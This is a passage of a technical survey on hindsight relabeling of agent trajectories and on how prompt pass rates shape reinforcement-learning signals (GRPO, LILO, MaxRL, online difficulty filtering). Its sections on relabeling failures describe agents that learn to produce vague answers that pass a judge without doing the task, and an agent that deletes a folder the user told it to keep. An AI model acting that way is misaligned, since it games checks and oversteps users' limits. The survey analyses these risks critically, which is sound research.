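If three of the eight attempts put the tape in the bowl, four fail and one is unclear, the mean score is about 0.44 and the standard deviation about 0.46. Each success then has an advantage of +1.21, the unclear attempt +0.13 and each failure −0.94. Under the original instruction, every advantage was zero. All eight attempts must share the same new instruction because GRPO compares them with one another.

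The robot produced these movements under a different instruction, so the update needs an importance weight. The exact weight for a step is the product of the probability ratios for that step and all earlier ones. If each ratio is 0.94, the product after 100 steps is 0.002. In Xu and colleagues' data, the median product was about two trillionths, and training with it did worse than plain GRPO. LfH uses only the current step's ratio, whose median was 0.94. This makes the update much more stable but biased, because it leaves out how the earlier steps would have differed under the new instruction.

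### What the robot learned

The main simulated tests used familiar scenes with new instructions. LfH matched GRPO's final performance after 6 training steps, while GRPO took about 30, and then exceeded it. LfH also outperformed a version of GRPO that used a learned reward for partial progress. LfH could use 70 to 80% of the groups of attempts, but GRPO could use only 20 to 40% because the rewards within each of the other groups were nearly uniform.

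One task was to close a microwave, which the robot never managed at first. Plain GRPO stayed at 0%. LfH learned from attempts that it relabeled as putting a mug in the microwave or pulling the door open, and it eventually reached 94%. The new instructions had to match the behaviour, because success fell to 0% when Xu and colleagues shuffled them among the groups but kept the same movements and scores. This effect was much stronger than in Ding's work, where random prompts still brought a small gain.

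Like Li and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found that attempts from partly successful groups were worth relabeling. Their best rule was to relabel any group with an average reward below 0.8. Relabeling only groups with almost no successes worked less well.

On a physical robot arm, success at the task with the green container and the bowl rose from zero to 56% after 160 attempts with LfH and to 22% with GRPO. Each method had only one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. At the start, the robot often picked up the tape regardless of the instruction. With GRPO, these attempts counted only as failures, but with relabeling the robot learned from them that it was holding the tape, which may have helped it connect other words with the right objects.

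LfH's labels come from video alone, and the same model writes the instruction and scores the attempts. To limit errors, the prompts list the objects in the scene and allow the answers "Nothing" and "unsure". Removing any of these slowed learning. Even so, when a robot's task was to put a wine bottle in a bowl, the model once described the robot as pouring out the bottle's contents. A separate query may catch such a mistake, but the same model could misread the video the same way twice.

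The methods differ most in how they check a new label, which ranges from no separate check to another run of the agent:

| Method | What changes | Who writes the new label | Check | How the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | The instruction, then the trajectory | A language model | A language model filters the pairs | Examples in the prompt, or fine-tuning |
| NNetNav | The instruction for an exploratory session | A language model | Pruning of sessions without a meaningful subtask | Fine-tuning |
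| AgentHER | The goal of a failed trajectory | GPT-4o mini | A second judge, Qwen2.5-72B | Fine-tuning and DPO |
| HSL | The goals of any trajectory, which it also shortens | Llama 3.3 70B | None during training | Fine-tuning on relabeled and expert data |
| ECHO | The goal and the trajectory | GPT-4o, which is also the agent | None before storage, though the model can decline | Workflows in memory |
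| BREW | The task, which the agent then attempts | GPT-4.1 | A grader scores the new attempt | Written advice in a library |
| LfH | The instruction for a group of attempts | Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model | A separate query to the same model | GRPO with a weight for each step |

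## What relabeled data can teach wrongly

Relabeling pairs a trajectory with a new request and treats it as a good response to that request. The pair is misleading if the trajectory doesn't fulfil the request, but it can also mislead when the label is true.

| Fault | Is the new label true? | What the model may learn |
|---|---|---|
| False label | No | To do work that passes the judge but isn't the task |
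| Luck taken for skill | Yes | To take an action that rarely reaches the goal |
| Drift towards easy goals | Yes | To do simple tasks well and neglect the rest |
| Erased constraint | Yes | To disregard a limit that a user set |

A more accurate judge only removes false labels.

### False labels with a pattern

Ding argues that AgentHER can tolerate some false labels, and gives a lower bound on its gain over training on successes alone:

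gain ≥ p × Δ − (1 − p) × ε

Here p is the judges' precision, the share of accepted pairs that are valid. Δ is the gain if every label were true, and ε is an upper limit on the harm from an invalid pair, on the same scale. With two judges, p is 0.971 on WebArena, so the bound is positive when ε is less than about 33 times Δ. The argument assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and Ding calls it a plausibility argument, not a guarantee.

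Ding's ablations allow a rough estimate of ε. With Qwen2.5-7B, full AgentHER gained 8.7 points with 2.9% of its labels invalid. Without the confidence filter, it gained 4.5 points with 15% invalid. If the bound were exact, Δ would be about 9.7 points and ε about 25. A bad pair would then hurt about 2.6 times as much as a good pair helps, far below the limit of 33. The same values predict a success rate of 25.5% with a single judge, close to the actual 25.7%.

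But the formula fails when the new prompts are random. Almost none of those labels can have been true, so it predicts a loss of about 25 points, which is more than the entire 17.8% success rate. The model instead gained 2.6 points. The harm from a bad pair therefore varies. Random errors probably do less harm partly because they contain no pattern for the model to learn. The grid-world agent in HIGhER also coped well with errors that Cideron and colleagues added at random.

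A judge's errors are more likely to have a pattern. AgentHER instructs its second judge to accept a request only if the trajectory's observations support every claim in it. This tests what the agent saw more than what it reported, which may explain the false accept in the GitLab example. Any agent that opens the right page but reports it badly could pass the same way. Li and colleagues give a similar example from ALFWorld. The relabeler described a trajectory as putting a cool tomato in the fridge, but the agent had only used the fridge to cool the tomato and never put it inside.

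At an error rate of 2.9%, about 62 of AgentHER's 2,144 accepted WebArena pairs would be invalid. If they all involve the same kind of request, and few valid pairs do, the model learns to handle that kind of request wrongly. Errors spread across many kinds of request would be outnumbered by valid pairs of each kind, but the precision would be 0.971 in both cases. Ding's raters found only four invalid pairs in their sample, too few to show whether the errors had anything in common.

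Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, derives a formula that does take the pattern into account. Russo studies methods in which a model imitates its own successful attempts, and asks what happens when the test of success is only a proxy for the true one. For a choice between actions at one point in a trajectory:

gain with the proxy ÷ gain with the true test = √(Ĩ ÷ I) × correlation

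The quantity I is the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their mean, and it measures how much the choice of action matters. Ĩ is the same quantity under the proxy. The correlation compares how good each action is on the real task with how good it is under the proxy. If the correlation is negative, imitating the attempts that pass the proxy makes the model worse at the real task.

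Suppose an agent has to list some items, and it ends half its attempts with a full list and half with a vague summary. The judge tends to accept the summaries because they sound complete:

| Ending | Share of attempts | Does the task | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Vague summary | 50% | 20% | 80% |

If the model imitates the accepted attempts, vague summaries rise to 57% of its answers. The judge's acceptance rate rises from 70% to 71%, while the true success rate falls from 40% to 37%. After ten rounds, 95% of the answers are vague summaries, and the judge accepts 79% of the answers, though only 22% do the task. If such requests are a small part of the data, the judge's overall precision will hardly reflect the problem.

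Adding an independent judge helps, but less than the rise in precision suggests. In Ding's sample, the second judge seems to have rejected about 60% of the first judge's false accepts. Two different models both made the remaining errors, so these are more likely to follow a pattern than the errors the second judge removed. Requiring both judges to agree can therefore raise both p and ε.

Checking with a program avoids this problem when the goal allows it. In PlanCraft, for instance, the environment's text names the item the agent crafted, so Li and colleagues don't need a language model to infer it. In every environment, HSL also gives expert demonstrations 70% of the weight in its loss, and these counteract a false label if they include correct examples of the same chore.

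### Luck taken for skill

Suppose an agent has two goals, A and B, and pursues each with a single action. For goal B it takes action b, which reaches B 90% of the time. For goal A it takes action a, which ends in B 10% of the time by chance. Users ask for A nine times as often as B, so 100 episodes look like this:

| Requested goal | Episodes | Action | Episodes that end in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10 | b | 9 |
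| A | 90 | a | 9 |

Hindsight relabeling assigns goal B to all 18 episodes that ended in B. Half of them contain action b and half contain action a. A model trained to imitate this data takes each action half the time when asked for B, so its success rate on B falls from 90% to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%. This happens even though every label is true and a perfect judge would have accepted them all.

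Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, show that this is a general problem with imitating relabeled trajectories. They prove that such training is equivalent to two steps:

1. **Averaging.** The agent's separate policies for different goals merge into one average policy, weighted by how often the agent pursues each goal in the current state.
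2. **Improvement.** For each goal, the method multiplies the average policy's probability of each action by the chance that the action leads to that goal, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

In the example, the average policy takes b only 10% of the time and reaches B in 18% of episodes, down from 90%. The improvement step raises success to 50%, which doesn't make up for the loss from averaging.

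Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the improvement step never makes the policy worse than the average. But they prove by counterexample that the result can be worse than the agent's original policy for that goal, and that repeated rounds can keep making it worse. In the example, if every episode that misses B ends in A, success on B falls from 90% to 50%, 40%, 33% and 29% over four rounds. More data or a larger network doesn't help, because the model is already fitting the relabeled data correctly.

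Averaging actions across goals does little harm when the goals call for similar actions, and it can help by pooling data. It has no effect if the agent visits different states for different goals. It does the most harm when the agent passes through the same states for goals that need different actions, which Eysenbach and colleagues expect to happen more often when tasks are varied and outcomes depend on chance. No averaging occurs if the agent pursues only one goal while collecting data. Self-training on correct answers is one such case, but it gives up the main benefit of relabeling, which is transferring experience between goals.

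To undo the averaging, Eysenbach and colleagues train a second model to predict the agent's actions without seeing the goal. Dividing the first model's probabilities by the second's shows how much each action helps:

| Action | Share of relabeled data for B | Share of all data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5.00 |
| a | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 |

The two actions' ratios are in the proportion nine to one, the same as their chances of reaching B. The corrected method then multiplies each ratio by the probability the old policy for B assigned to that action. Here the old policy always took b, so the corrected policy does too, and success stays at 90%.

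This correction isn't quite enough to prove convergence, because the ratio describes success under the average policy rather than the policy for the requested goal. The provable version therefore also discards a relabeled trajectory unless its probability under the new goal is within a factor of 1 ± ε of its probability under the original one. (This ε is unrelated to Ding's.) The final policy's expected return is then at most 2γε ÷ (1 − γ)² below the best possible. With γ = 0.99, this limit is 19,800 times ε. Returns never exceed 1, so the guarantee has little practical value unless the filter is extremely strict. Eysenbach and colleagues left the filter out of their main experiments and found that the correction worked without it.

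One small navigation task had two targets, one requested nine times as often as the other. Ordinary imitation failed to learn the best route to the rarer target, but the corrected method learned near-optimal routes to both. On a standard set of simulated tasks, such as opening a door or pushing a puck, the correction produced a median gain of only 3%. The median gain rose to 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions in the data and to 62% when they skewed the goals. They suggest that the problem may not show up on standard benchmarks because the data in those benchmarks are close to uniform.

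This is consistent with Russo's later proof that imitating successes exactly, with a true test of success, never lowers the success rate below that of the policy that produced the data. For data pooled across goals, that policy is the average policy. In the example, I is 1.78, which in Russo's theory equals the relative gain. The success rate rises from the average policy's 18% to 50%, a gain of 178%, and the fall from 90% doesn't enter the comparison. Russo leaves open whether repeated rounds converge, which is the subject of *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026).

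Russo also distinguishes text generation from tasks with chance outcomes. When a trajectory succeeds partly by luck, a model can imitate its actions but can't recreate the luck. In text generation, the environment contributes no luck because each new token is just added to the text so far. If the check is also deterministic, a model that reproduced the relabeled replies exactly would satisfy the new goal every time. This problem therefore affects methods that relabel single replies much less, though real models only approximate their training data.

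Agents have no such protection. The outside services in ToolBench are unreliable, and even a predictable environment can involve luck if the agent can't see all of it. An agent looking for a mug may open the right cabinet first by chance, and a model trained to imitate it learns to try that cabinet first in other kitchens.

The theory behind HSL doesn't rule this out. The proof of its error bound assumes that the relabeled data cover every situation an expert could meet. Even if the agent fits the relabeled data perfectly, the bound still includes a C × δ term for relabeled actions that differ from the expert's. For goal B in the example, an expert always takes b, but b is only half of the relabeled actions, so δ is 0.5. Masking wouldn't reduce δ, because action a did lead to B and so counts as relevant. Li and colleagues also prove that if two agents fit the expert data equally well, the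 one that fits the relabeled data better has the smaller error bound. But the bound is only an upper limit, so that agent may still make more errors.

Keeping the original pair as a negative example can even make the problem worse. AgentHER's DPO loss trains the model to treat a failed trajectory as a better fit for its new goal than for its original one. In the example, nine attempts at A ended in B by bad luck. Each would teach the model that action a suits B better than A, although a reaches B only 10% of the time. Successful attempts at A would counteract this, but the DPO comparison doesn't include them.

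Running the relabeled task again is a better remedy. Suppose the program repeats the action from each of the 18 relabeled episodes and keeps only the episodes whose action reaches B again. On average, it keeps 8.1 of the nine episodes with b and 0.9 of the nine with a. The data are then 90% b, and imitation succeeds 82% of the time instead of 50%. BREW's fresh attempt at each new task provides a similar check, but both methods need an environment that the program can reset.

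### Drift towards easy goals

Agents achieve some goals by accident much more often than others, so relabeled data contain too many of those goals. Li and colleagues measured this in ALFWorld for an agent trained with 800 expert demonstrations. The expert data contain about equal numbers of tasks that require putting one object somewhere and tasks that require putting two objects in the same place. In the relabeled data, the one-object tasks are roughly twice as common as the two-object tasks, which makes sense because an agent has to place the first object before it can place the second. Tasks that require examining an object under a lamp make up less than 5% of the relabeled data, since an agent seldom does this by chance.

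The agent's results followed the same pattern. It succeeded every time at placing one object, did noticeably worse at placing two, and completed only 54.85% of the lamp tasks. This shows that relabeling adds the least practice for tasks the agent never completes by chance, which are often the ones where it needs the most help. It doesn't prove that relabeling caused the weakness on lamp tasks, because those were also the rarest in the expert data.

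HSL's sampling weights are meant to counter this drift, but they can only change how often existing demonstrations are sampled. They also favor longer tasks rather than rarer ones, so a short task that agents seldom achieve by accident gets no extra weight. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of goals still doesn't match the original data and that the agent needs to explore more widely. However, HSL keeps assigning tasks from the original training set, so the requests themselves don't become easier.

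Ding looked for a similar narrowing in AgentHER and found that the relabeled goals were more varied than the original ones. A program sorted the goals into 18 clusters by meaning. The 500 original successes covered 11 clusters, and the 2,144 relabeled goals covered 14, including price-range comparison and searches across several sites. The relabeled goals were also spread more evenly, with an entropy of 2.47 compared with 1.83, which is equivalent to about 12 equally common clusters instead of 6.

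Some of this increase may come from having four times as many goals, and the successes were a poor baseline because agents succeed more often at easy tasks. The clusters also group goals by meaning, not difficulty. In one of Ding's examples, the original request was for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that opens after 9 pm on Sundays and has vegan menus. The new request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant there with a vegan menu. Both are restaurant searches, but the second is much easier. It may also be mislabeled, because the judges cited only a rating of at least 4.5, which doesn't show that the restaurant was the best rated.

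Another option is to label some outcomes as failures for every goal and discard them. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this in a corridor where an agent had to learn to go far to the left or far to the right. Counting every position as a success for one direction or the other worked better with little data, because it discarded less, but counting only the far ends worked better with plenty of data.

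Relabeling may also favour goals that are easy to describe. AgentHER's list of what the agent achieved is unlikely to include leaving a file alone or asking before making a purchase, so the relabeled data will contain few requests for restraint.

### Erased constraints

Relabeling can remove a user's limit on how the agent may do a task. AgentHER discards trajectories with major errors but keeps those with constraint violations, which it counts as minor. The new request then usually leaves out the limit that the agent broke. Constraint violations make up 30.7% of the failures on WebArena and 17.6% of those on ToolBench.

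This is often harmless. The agent that found the $312 desk did useful work for someone who only wants to compare prices, and the $300 limit was one person's preference.

Most users would want certain other limits even without stating them. Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space without touching the archive folder, and the agent deletes the archive. A relabeler could shorten the request to "free some disk space." The new label is true, because the disk does have more space. But the pair teaches the model that deleting an archive is a good response to anyone who asks for space and doesn't think to mention the archive.

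AgentHER's checks can easily miss this. The relabeler receives the original request only as a guide to style, with instructions not to refer to it. The second judge receives only the trajectory and the new request. The human raters didn't see the original request or the reason for the failure either, so they would count a label that erased a constraint as valid. In the restaurant example, the judges' rationale is that the dropped conditions are "satisfied vacuously" because the new request doesn't contain them. Running the task again wouldn't expose the problem either, since deleting the archive frees the space every time.

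HiR also deletes unmet constraints, but it keeps the original pair in training as a failure, which teaches the model that the constraint matters. AgentHER's fine-tuning data have no such negative examples. Its DPO data do, but the loss depends only on how much more training raises the trajectory's log-probability under the new request than under the original. If the increases are 3 and 1, the loss goes down even though the forbidden behaviour has become more likely under both requests. Neither method teaches the model what to do when a user leaves a sensible limit unstated.

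The best evidence on whether models keep to constraints comes from HiR, and it is reassuring but limited. Zhang and colleagues' models became better at following explicit instructions, including on the benchmarks that code can check. But those constraints don't concern matters such as permission to delete files or spend money. Zhang and colleagues also don't test a version without the original failures, so the results don't show how much the negative examples contribute. They also tested the models on mathematics, science and general knowledge, where scores changed by between −2.4 and +2.8 points.

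Ding does not separately report how often agents follow a task's constraints. AgentHER's higher success rates are indirect evidence that agents still follow them after training, because an agent that ignores a task's constraints should fail the task. But an agent can succeed more often overall and still break more constraints when it fails. Ding breaks down failures by type only for the original GPT-3.5 trajectories. The same breakdown for agents before and after training on relabeled data would show whether they broke constraints more often after training.

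None of these three studies measures how relabeling affects safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks treat all goals as equally valuable and safe, but in real use an unintended goal may be worthless to the user or even malicious. They suggest scoring each new goal against the user's original instruction and using a safeguard model to filter out harmful goals. Catching erased constraints requires the comparison with the original instruction, because a request to free some disk space looks harmless on its own.

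## How the pass rate of a prompt sets its learning signal

A difficulty curriculum changes only how often the model trains on each prompt, so it can't erase a constraint or attach a false description. The usual advice is to favour prompts that the model solves about half the time, and a short calculation supports this for the simplest form of reinforcement learning. But the best pass rate also depends on the training rule, the penalty for drifting from the initial model and the structure of the problem, and each of these can lower it, which favours harder prompts.

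### Why the signal peaks in the middle

Take one prompt with pass rate p and a reward of 1 or 0. Every answer has a score vector, the gradient of its log-probability, which shows how to change each of the model's weights to make that answer more likely. Let μ₊ be the mean score vector of the successful answers and μ₋ that of the failed ones. The expected policy gradient then follows in three steps:

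1. The policy gradient averages reward times score vector over all answers. Failures have zero reward, so ∇p = p μ₊.
2. The average score vector over all answers is zero, because making some answers more likely must make others less likely. Hence p μ₊ + (1 − p) μ₋ = 0.
3. Write p μ₊ as (1 − p) × p μ₊ + p × p μ₊. By step 2, the last p μ₊ equals −(1 − p) μ₋.

Putting these together gives:

∇p = p(1 − p) × (μ₊ − μ₋)

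The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the reward. It is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and about 0.01 at 1%. At low pass rates the model has few successes to learn from, and at high pass rates it has few failures to compare its successes with.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which leaves √(p(1 − p)) × (μ₊ − μ₋). The square-root factor still peaks at a 50% pass rate but falls off more slowly than p(1 − p). *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) derives the same factor for GRPO's full objective, except the drift penalty. It argues that this is a flaw because the factor depends only on the pass rate, so GRPO gives every success in a group the same credit, whether or not the model already strongly prefers that answer to the failures.

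The peak at 50% also depends on the difference μ₊ − μ₋ being equally large for every prompt. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the model gets each step on a given prompt right with the same probability, and training adjusts one number, the log-odds of a correct step. A success on a hard prompt then contains ten correct steps that the model often gets wrong, so there is more to reinforce. The difference grows from 1 on the easiest prompts to almost 10 on the hardest, which moves the peak to a pass rate of 39% for the plain gradient and about 25% for GRPO's.

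### The chance of a mixed group

These formulas describe averages over many groups. A single group produces a gradient only if it contains both a success and a failure. For G attempts, the probability of this is:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The table uses groups of G = 16 responses. The last column averages GRPO's factor over these groups, counting a group as zero if its responses all pass or all fail. The values are symmetric around a 50% pass rate, so 90% has the same values as 10%.

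| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group | p(1 − p) | √(p(1 − p)) | GRPO's average factor, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 14.9% | 0.010 | 0.099 | 0.037 |
| 5% | 56.0% | 0.048 | 0.218 | 0.155 |
| 10% | 81.5% | 0.090 | 0.300 | 0.256 |
| 25% | 99.0% | 0.188 | 0.433 | 0.412 |
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.484 |

The square-root formula is accurate for prompts of medium difficulty but overstates the signal from hard ones. At a pass rate of 1%, the actual factor is only slightly more than a third of the formula's value, because 85% of the groups contain no success.

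Increasing the group size from 16 to 64 attempts raises the chance of a mixed group from 15% to 47% at a pass rate of 1%. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) uses this effect to explain why larger groups consistently improved single-attempt accuracy in its experiments, though its analysis is an idealized first-order approximation. The chance of at least one success in several attempts improved less consistently. At a pass rate of 1%, each success still takes 100 attempts on average, regardless of group size.

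### One success among seven failures

Dividing by the standard deviation also increases the weight of a rare success relative to a common one. If one answer in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38. If four pass, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. GRPO therefore gives the lone success 2.65 times the weight of a success in the evenly split group. Without the division, the two successes would have advantages of +0.875 and +0.5, a ratio of 1.75.

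The even group still has the larger total effect, because its four successes have a combined advantage of 4. The division narrows the difference between hard and middling prompts without reversing it. It treats easy prompts the same way, so if seven answers pass, the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65.

### Learnability as an upper limit

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) selects training questions by their learnability, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the question's pass rate. In the main version of the method, each step draws four times as many questions as it needs, samples eight answers to each, and trains on the questions with the highest estimated learnability.

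They argue that, for a small update, the expected improvement is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. If certain quantities are uncorrelated, that squared length is at most the learnability, p(1 − p), times a factor that measures the size of the score vectors. Because this is only an upper limit, low learnability rules out a large improvement, but high learnability doesn't guarantee one. *Prompt replay* (2026) uses the same argument to conclude that a 50% pass rate is optimal, but an upper limit alone can't establish that.

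If μ₊ − μ₋ is equally large for every question, the squared length of the exact gradient is proportional to p²(1 − p)². A question with a pass rate of 10% would then bring 13% of the improvement of one at 50%, rather than the 36% expected judging by the learnability scores. LILO chooses the same questions with either measure, because both rank them in the same order.

Foster and colleagues also conclude that dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, removes the gradient's dependence on learnability. This holds for the typical size of one answer's contribution to the update, but not for the average over answers. Contributions from different answers partly cancel, and their average still contains the factor √(p(1 − p)), so a larger share of the update is noise when a prompt is very hard or very easy.

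In the experiments, models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained on three sets of mathematics problems. With LILO, they matched the best accuracy of ordinary training in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer steps, and their final accuracy was 1.6 to 2.7 points higher. Each step took longer because of the extra sampling. With PPO, the time per step rose from 220 to 280 seconds, which would reduce a 2.5-fold speed-up in steps to about twofold in time. GRPO had the smallest speed-up, but that run also used a different model and dataset from the others, so the division may not be the reason.

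### A lower bound that fails

Bae and colleagues base their case for online difficulty filtering on a lower bound. They consider training that maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the initial policy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A small β means a weak penalty and therefore strong optimization. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every successful answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Bae and colleagues state that:

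divergence between initial and optimal policy ≥ p(1 − p) ÷ (2β²)

The right-hand side is largest at 50%, and they infer that prompts near this pass rate have the most to teach. But for a reward of 1 or 0, the divergence has an exact formula, so the claim is easy to check:

divergence = log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p ÷ β

| Pass rate | Divergence, β = 1 | Stated minimum, β = 1 | Divergence, β = 0.1 | Stated minimum, β = 0.1 |
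|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.007 | 0.005 | 5.30 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.059 | 0.045 | 6.70 | 4.50 |
| 50% | 0.120 | 0.125 | 4.31 | 12.50 |
| 90% | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.89 | 4.50 |

At a pass rate of 50% and β = 1, the divergence is 0.120, below the stated minimum of 0.125. With β = 0.1, the stated minimum is almost three times the true value. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result about bounded random quantities, implies that the divergence at 50% is *at most* 1 ÷ (8β²), the value that Bae and colleagues give as the minimum. Their inequality also fails for every β at pass rates above 50%, and below 50% it holds only if β is large enough.

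The expression is only an approximation, which becomes accurate as β grows. The proof expands the divergence in powers of 1/β and drops the later terms, even though they can be negative. In the paper's first version, from April 2025, the condition that 1/β must be small appears only in an appendix. Bae and colleagues don't correct the claim in the conference version of March 2026, and they still write in its abstract that the variance of success puts a lower bound on expected improvement. *LearnAlign* (2025), a method for selecting training data, cites the bound as part of the theoretical justification for its own p(1 − p) score.

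The exact formula also moves the best pass rate. The divergence is largest at:

p = β − 1 ÷ (e^(1/β) − 1)

The pass rate with the largest divergence approaches 50% only when β is very large, and is about 42% for β = 1 and 10% for β = 0.1. With β = 0.1, even a prompt with a pass rate of 1% has a larger divergence than one at 50%. By Bae and colleagues' own measure, strong optimization therefore favours harder prompts.

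Even a correct bound of this kind would not show which prompts the model learns from fastest, because the divergence measures how far away the optimal policy is, not how quickly training approaches it. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would solve the 1% prompt 99.6% of the time, yet most groups of 16 attempts would give the model nothing to learn from. The gradient calculation is a better argument for prompts with middling pass rates. Bae and colleagues' experiments, in which middle bands did best, also support using these prompts and don't depend on the bound.

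### Objectives that favour hard prompts

The gradient calculation assumes that training should maximize the average pass rate. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the choice of advantage determines what training maximizes. Using the plain reward of 1 or 0 as the advantage maximizes the average of the pass rate p, while GRPO approximately maximizes the average of arcsin(√p).

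The objective determines how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another. In plain reinforcement learning, raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% is worth as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. Under GRPO's objective, the first improvement is worth about four times as much as the second, and if the objective is the log of the pass rate, it is worth 35 times as much.

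Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, argue for log p as the objective because maximum likelihood is standard in supervised learning. Their method, MaxRL, aims to increase log p, as TRICE does. The gradient of log p is ∇p ÷ p, which equals μ₊ by step 1 of the derivation.

MaxRL estimates μ₊ by dividing the sum of the successes' score vectors by the number of successes, whereas plain reinforcement learning divides by the number of attempts. To reduce noise, it also subtracts the mean reward, as GRPO does, but then divides by that mean instead of the standard deviation. A single success in eight attempts gets an advantage of +7, while each of four successes in eight gets +1. The hard prompt's successes now have the larger total advantage, 7 compared with 4.

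A finite group can only approximate the log objective, because it still yields nothing when every attempt fails. Tajwar and colleagues show that ∇ log p is an infinite sum:

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Here pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Plain reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of the series for log p. With N attempts, MaxRL's basic estimator matches the gradient of the first N terms on average. More sampling therefore brings MaxRL's objective closer to log p, whereas in plain reinforcement learning it only reduces the noise.

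The next table shows the weight that each rule puts on ∇p. The finite-group rows are averages that include the groups without a signal.

| Rule | Weight formula | Pass rate 1% | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, unlimited attempts | 1 ÷ √(p(1 − p)) | 10.1 | 2.0 | 10.1 |
| GRPO, 16 attempts | — | 3.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 ÷ p | 100 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
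| MaxRL, 16 attempts | (1 − (1 − p)^16) ÷ p | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With 16 attempts per prompt, MaxRL gives a prompt with a 1% pass rate about four times as much weight as GRPO does, though far less than true maximum likelihood would. Unlike GRPO, it gives no extra weight to prompts that the model almost always solves. If μ₊ − μ₋ is the same for every prompt, the signal from the log objective grows steadily as prompts get harder, but MaxRL's signal with 16 attempts peaks at a pass rate of about 16%.

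Tajwar and colleagues report that MaxRL matched or beat GRPO and another standard method in every setting they tried. On mathematics, when a perfect verifier picked the best of many answers, models trained with MaxRL needed as few as a twentieth as many attempts at test time as those trained with GRPO to perform equally well. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (2026) also reduces the weight of easy questions and reports gains of about 2 to 3%, but it also changes how the model samples answers, so the gain isn't due to the weighting alone.

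Giving rare successes more weight is different from training only on hard prompts. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained three models with GRPO on subsets of different difficulty. The medium subset gave the best average scores, but only 0.45 to 0.96 points above training on all the data. The hard subset lowered the average by 5.75, 11.24 and 1.07 points. The study attributes this to prompts that stay unsolved, while hard prompts with an occasional success can still be useful. MaxRL can't help with the unsolved prompts either, because they have no successes to weight more heavily.

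### When every attempt fails

Bae and colleagues describe the initial policy as already optimal, given the model's capability, for a prompt with a pass rate of exactly zero. This is correct within their formula, which multiplies the probability of successful answers and so leaves a probability of zero unchanged. But a language model gives almost any text some probability, so the true pass rate is rarely zero. If it is one in a million and β is 0.05, the optimal policy would solve the prompt 99.8% of the time. With 16 attempts per group, however, the initial policy would produce a success in only about one group in 62,500, so training has almost no chance of finding this improvement by sampling.

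The program can also only estimate the pass rate. If the model solves a prompt 17% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group still fail about once in 20 groups, and at a pass rate of 1% they usually all fail. A prompt with no observed successes can therefore still have a nonzero pass rate, which may be why ordinary reinforcement learning could make progress on the hard problems in the POPE experiments.

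A group of failures could still provide a signal if the program made all the failed answers less likely. Subtracting the mean score vector, as MaxRL does to reduce noise, would have this effect. Tajwar and colleagues skip this subtraction when no attempt succeeds, because skipping it is simpler and worked better in their experiments.

These formulas describe how training on a prompt changes that prompt's own pass rate. Because the same weights handle every prompt, an update on one prompt can also lower the pass rate of another or raise it, even from near zero. A prompt with a 50% pass rate can have the strongest signal in the batch and still teach the model little that helps on other prompts.

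## Filtering prompts by pass rate during training

A model's pass rates change as it learns, so problems of suitable difficulty early in training may be too easy later. Online difficulty filtering measures the pass rate again each time a prompt comes up and trains only on prompts whose pass rate falls within a chosen range. For prompts that stay in the batch, the measurement requires no extra attempts, because GRPO already needs a group of attempts at each prompt. The extra compute is spent generating attempts that the program discards.

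### Sample, filter, refill

Bae and colleagues use this procedure for each update:

1. The program takes the prompts that it has sampled least often so far.
2. The current model writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the verifier marks them.
3. The program calculates the pass rate. With a band of 0.3 to 0.7, it keeps groups with 5 to 11 right answers and discards the others.
4. It repeats this with more prompts until the batch holds 16 groups.
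5. It computes GRPO's advantages and updates the model.

Step 4 keeps the batch size constant. Bae and colleagues cite a visual reasoning project in which dropping prompts made training less stable because the number of prompts left in each batch kept changing.

To save time, the program works on many prompts in parallel and cancels the unfinished ones as soon as the batch is full. These tend to be prompts with long answers, which are often the harder ones. A cancelled prompt doesn't count as sampled, though, so it comes up early in the next step.

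### Dropping only the extremes

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the widest possible band of pass rates. Its rule, dynamic sampling, drops a prompt only if all 16 answers to it are right or all are wrong. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calls such sets of answers "silent groups".

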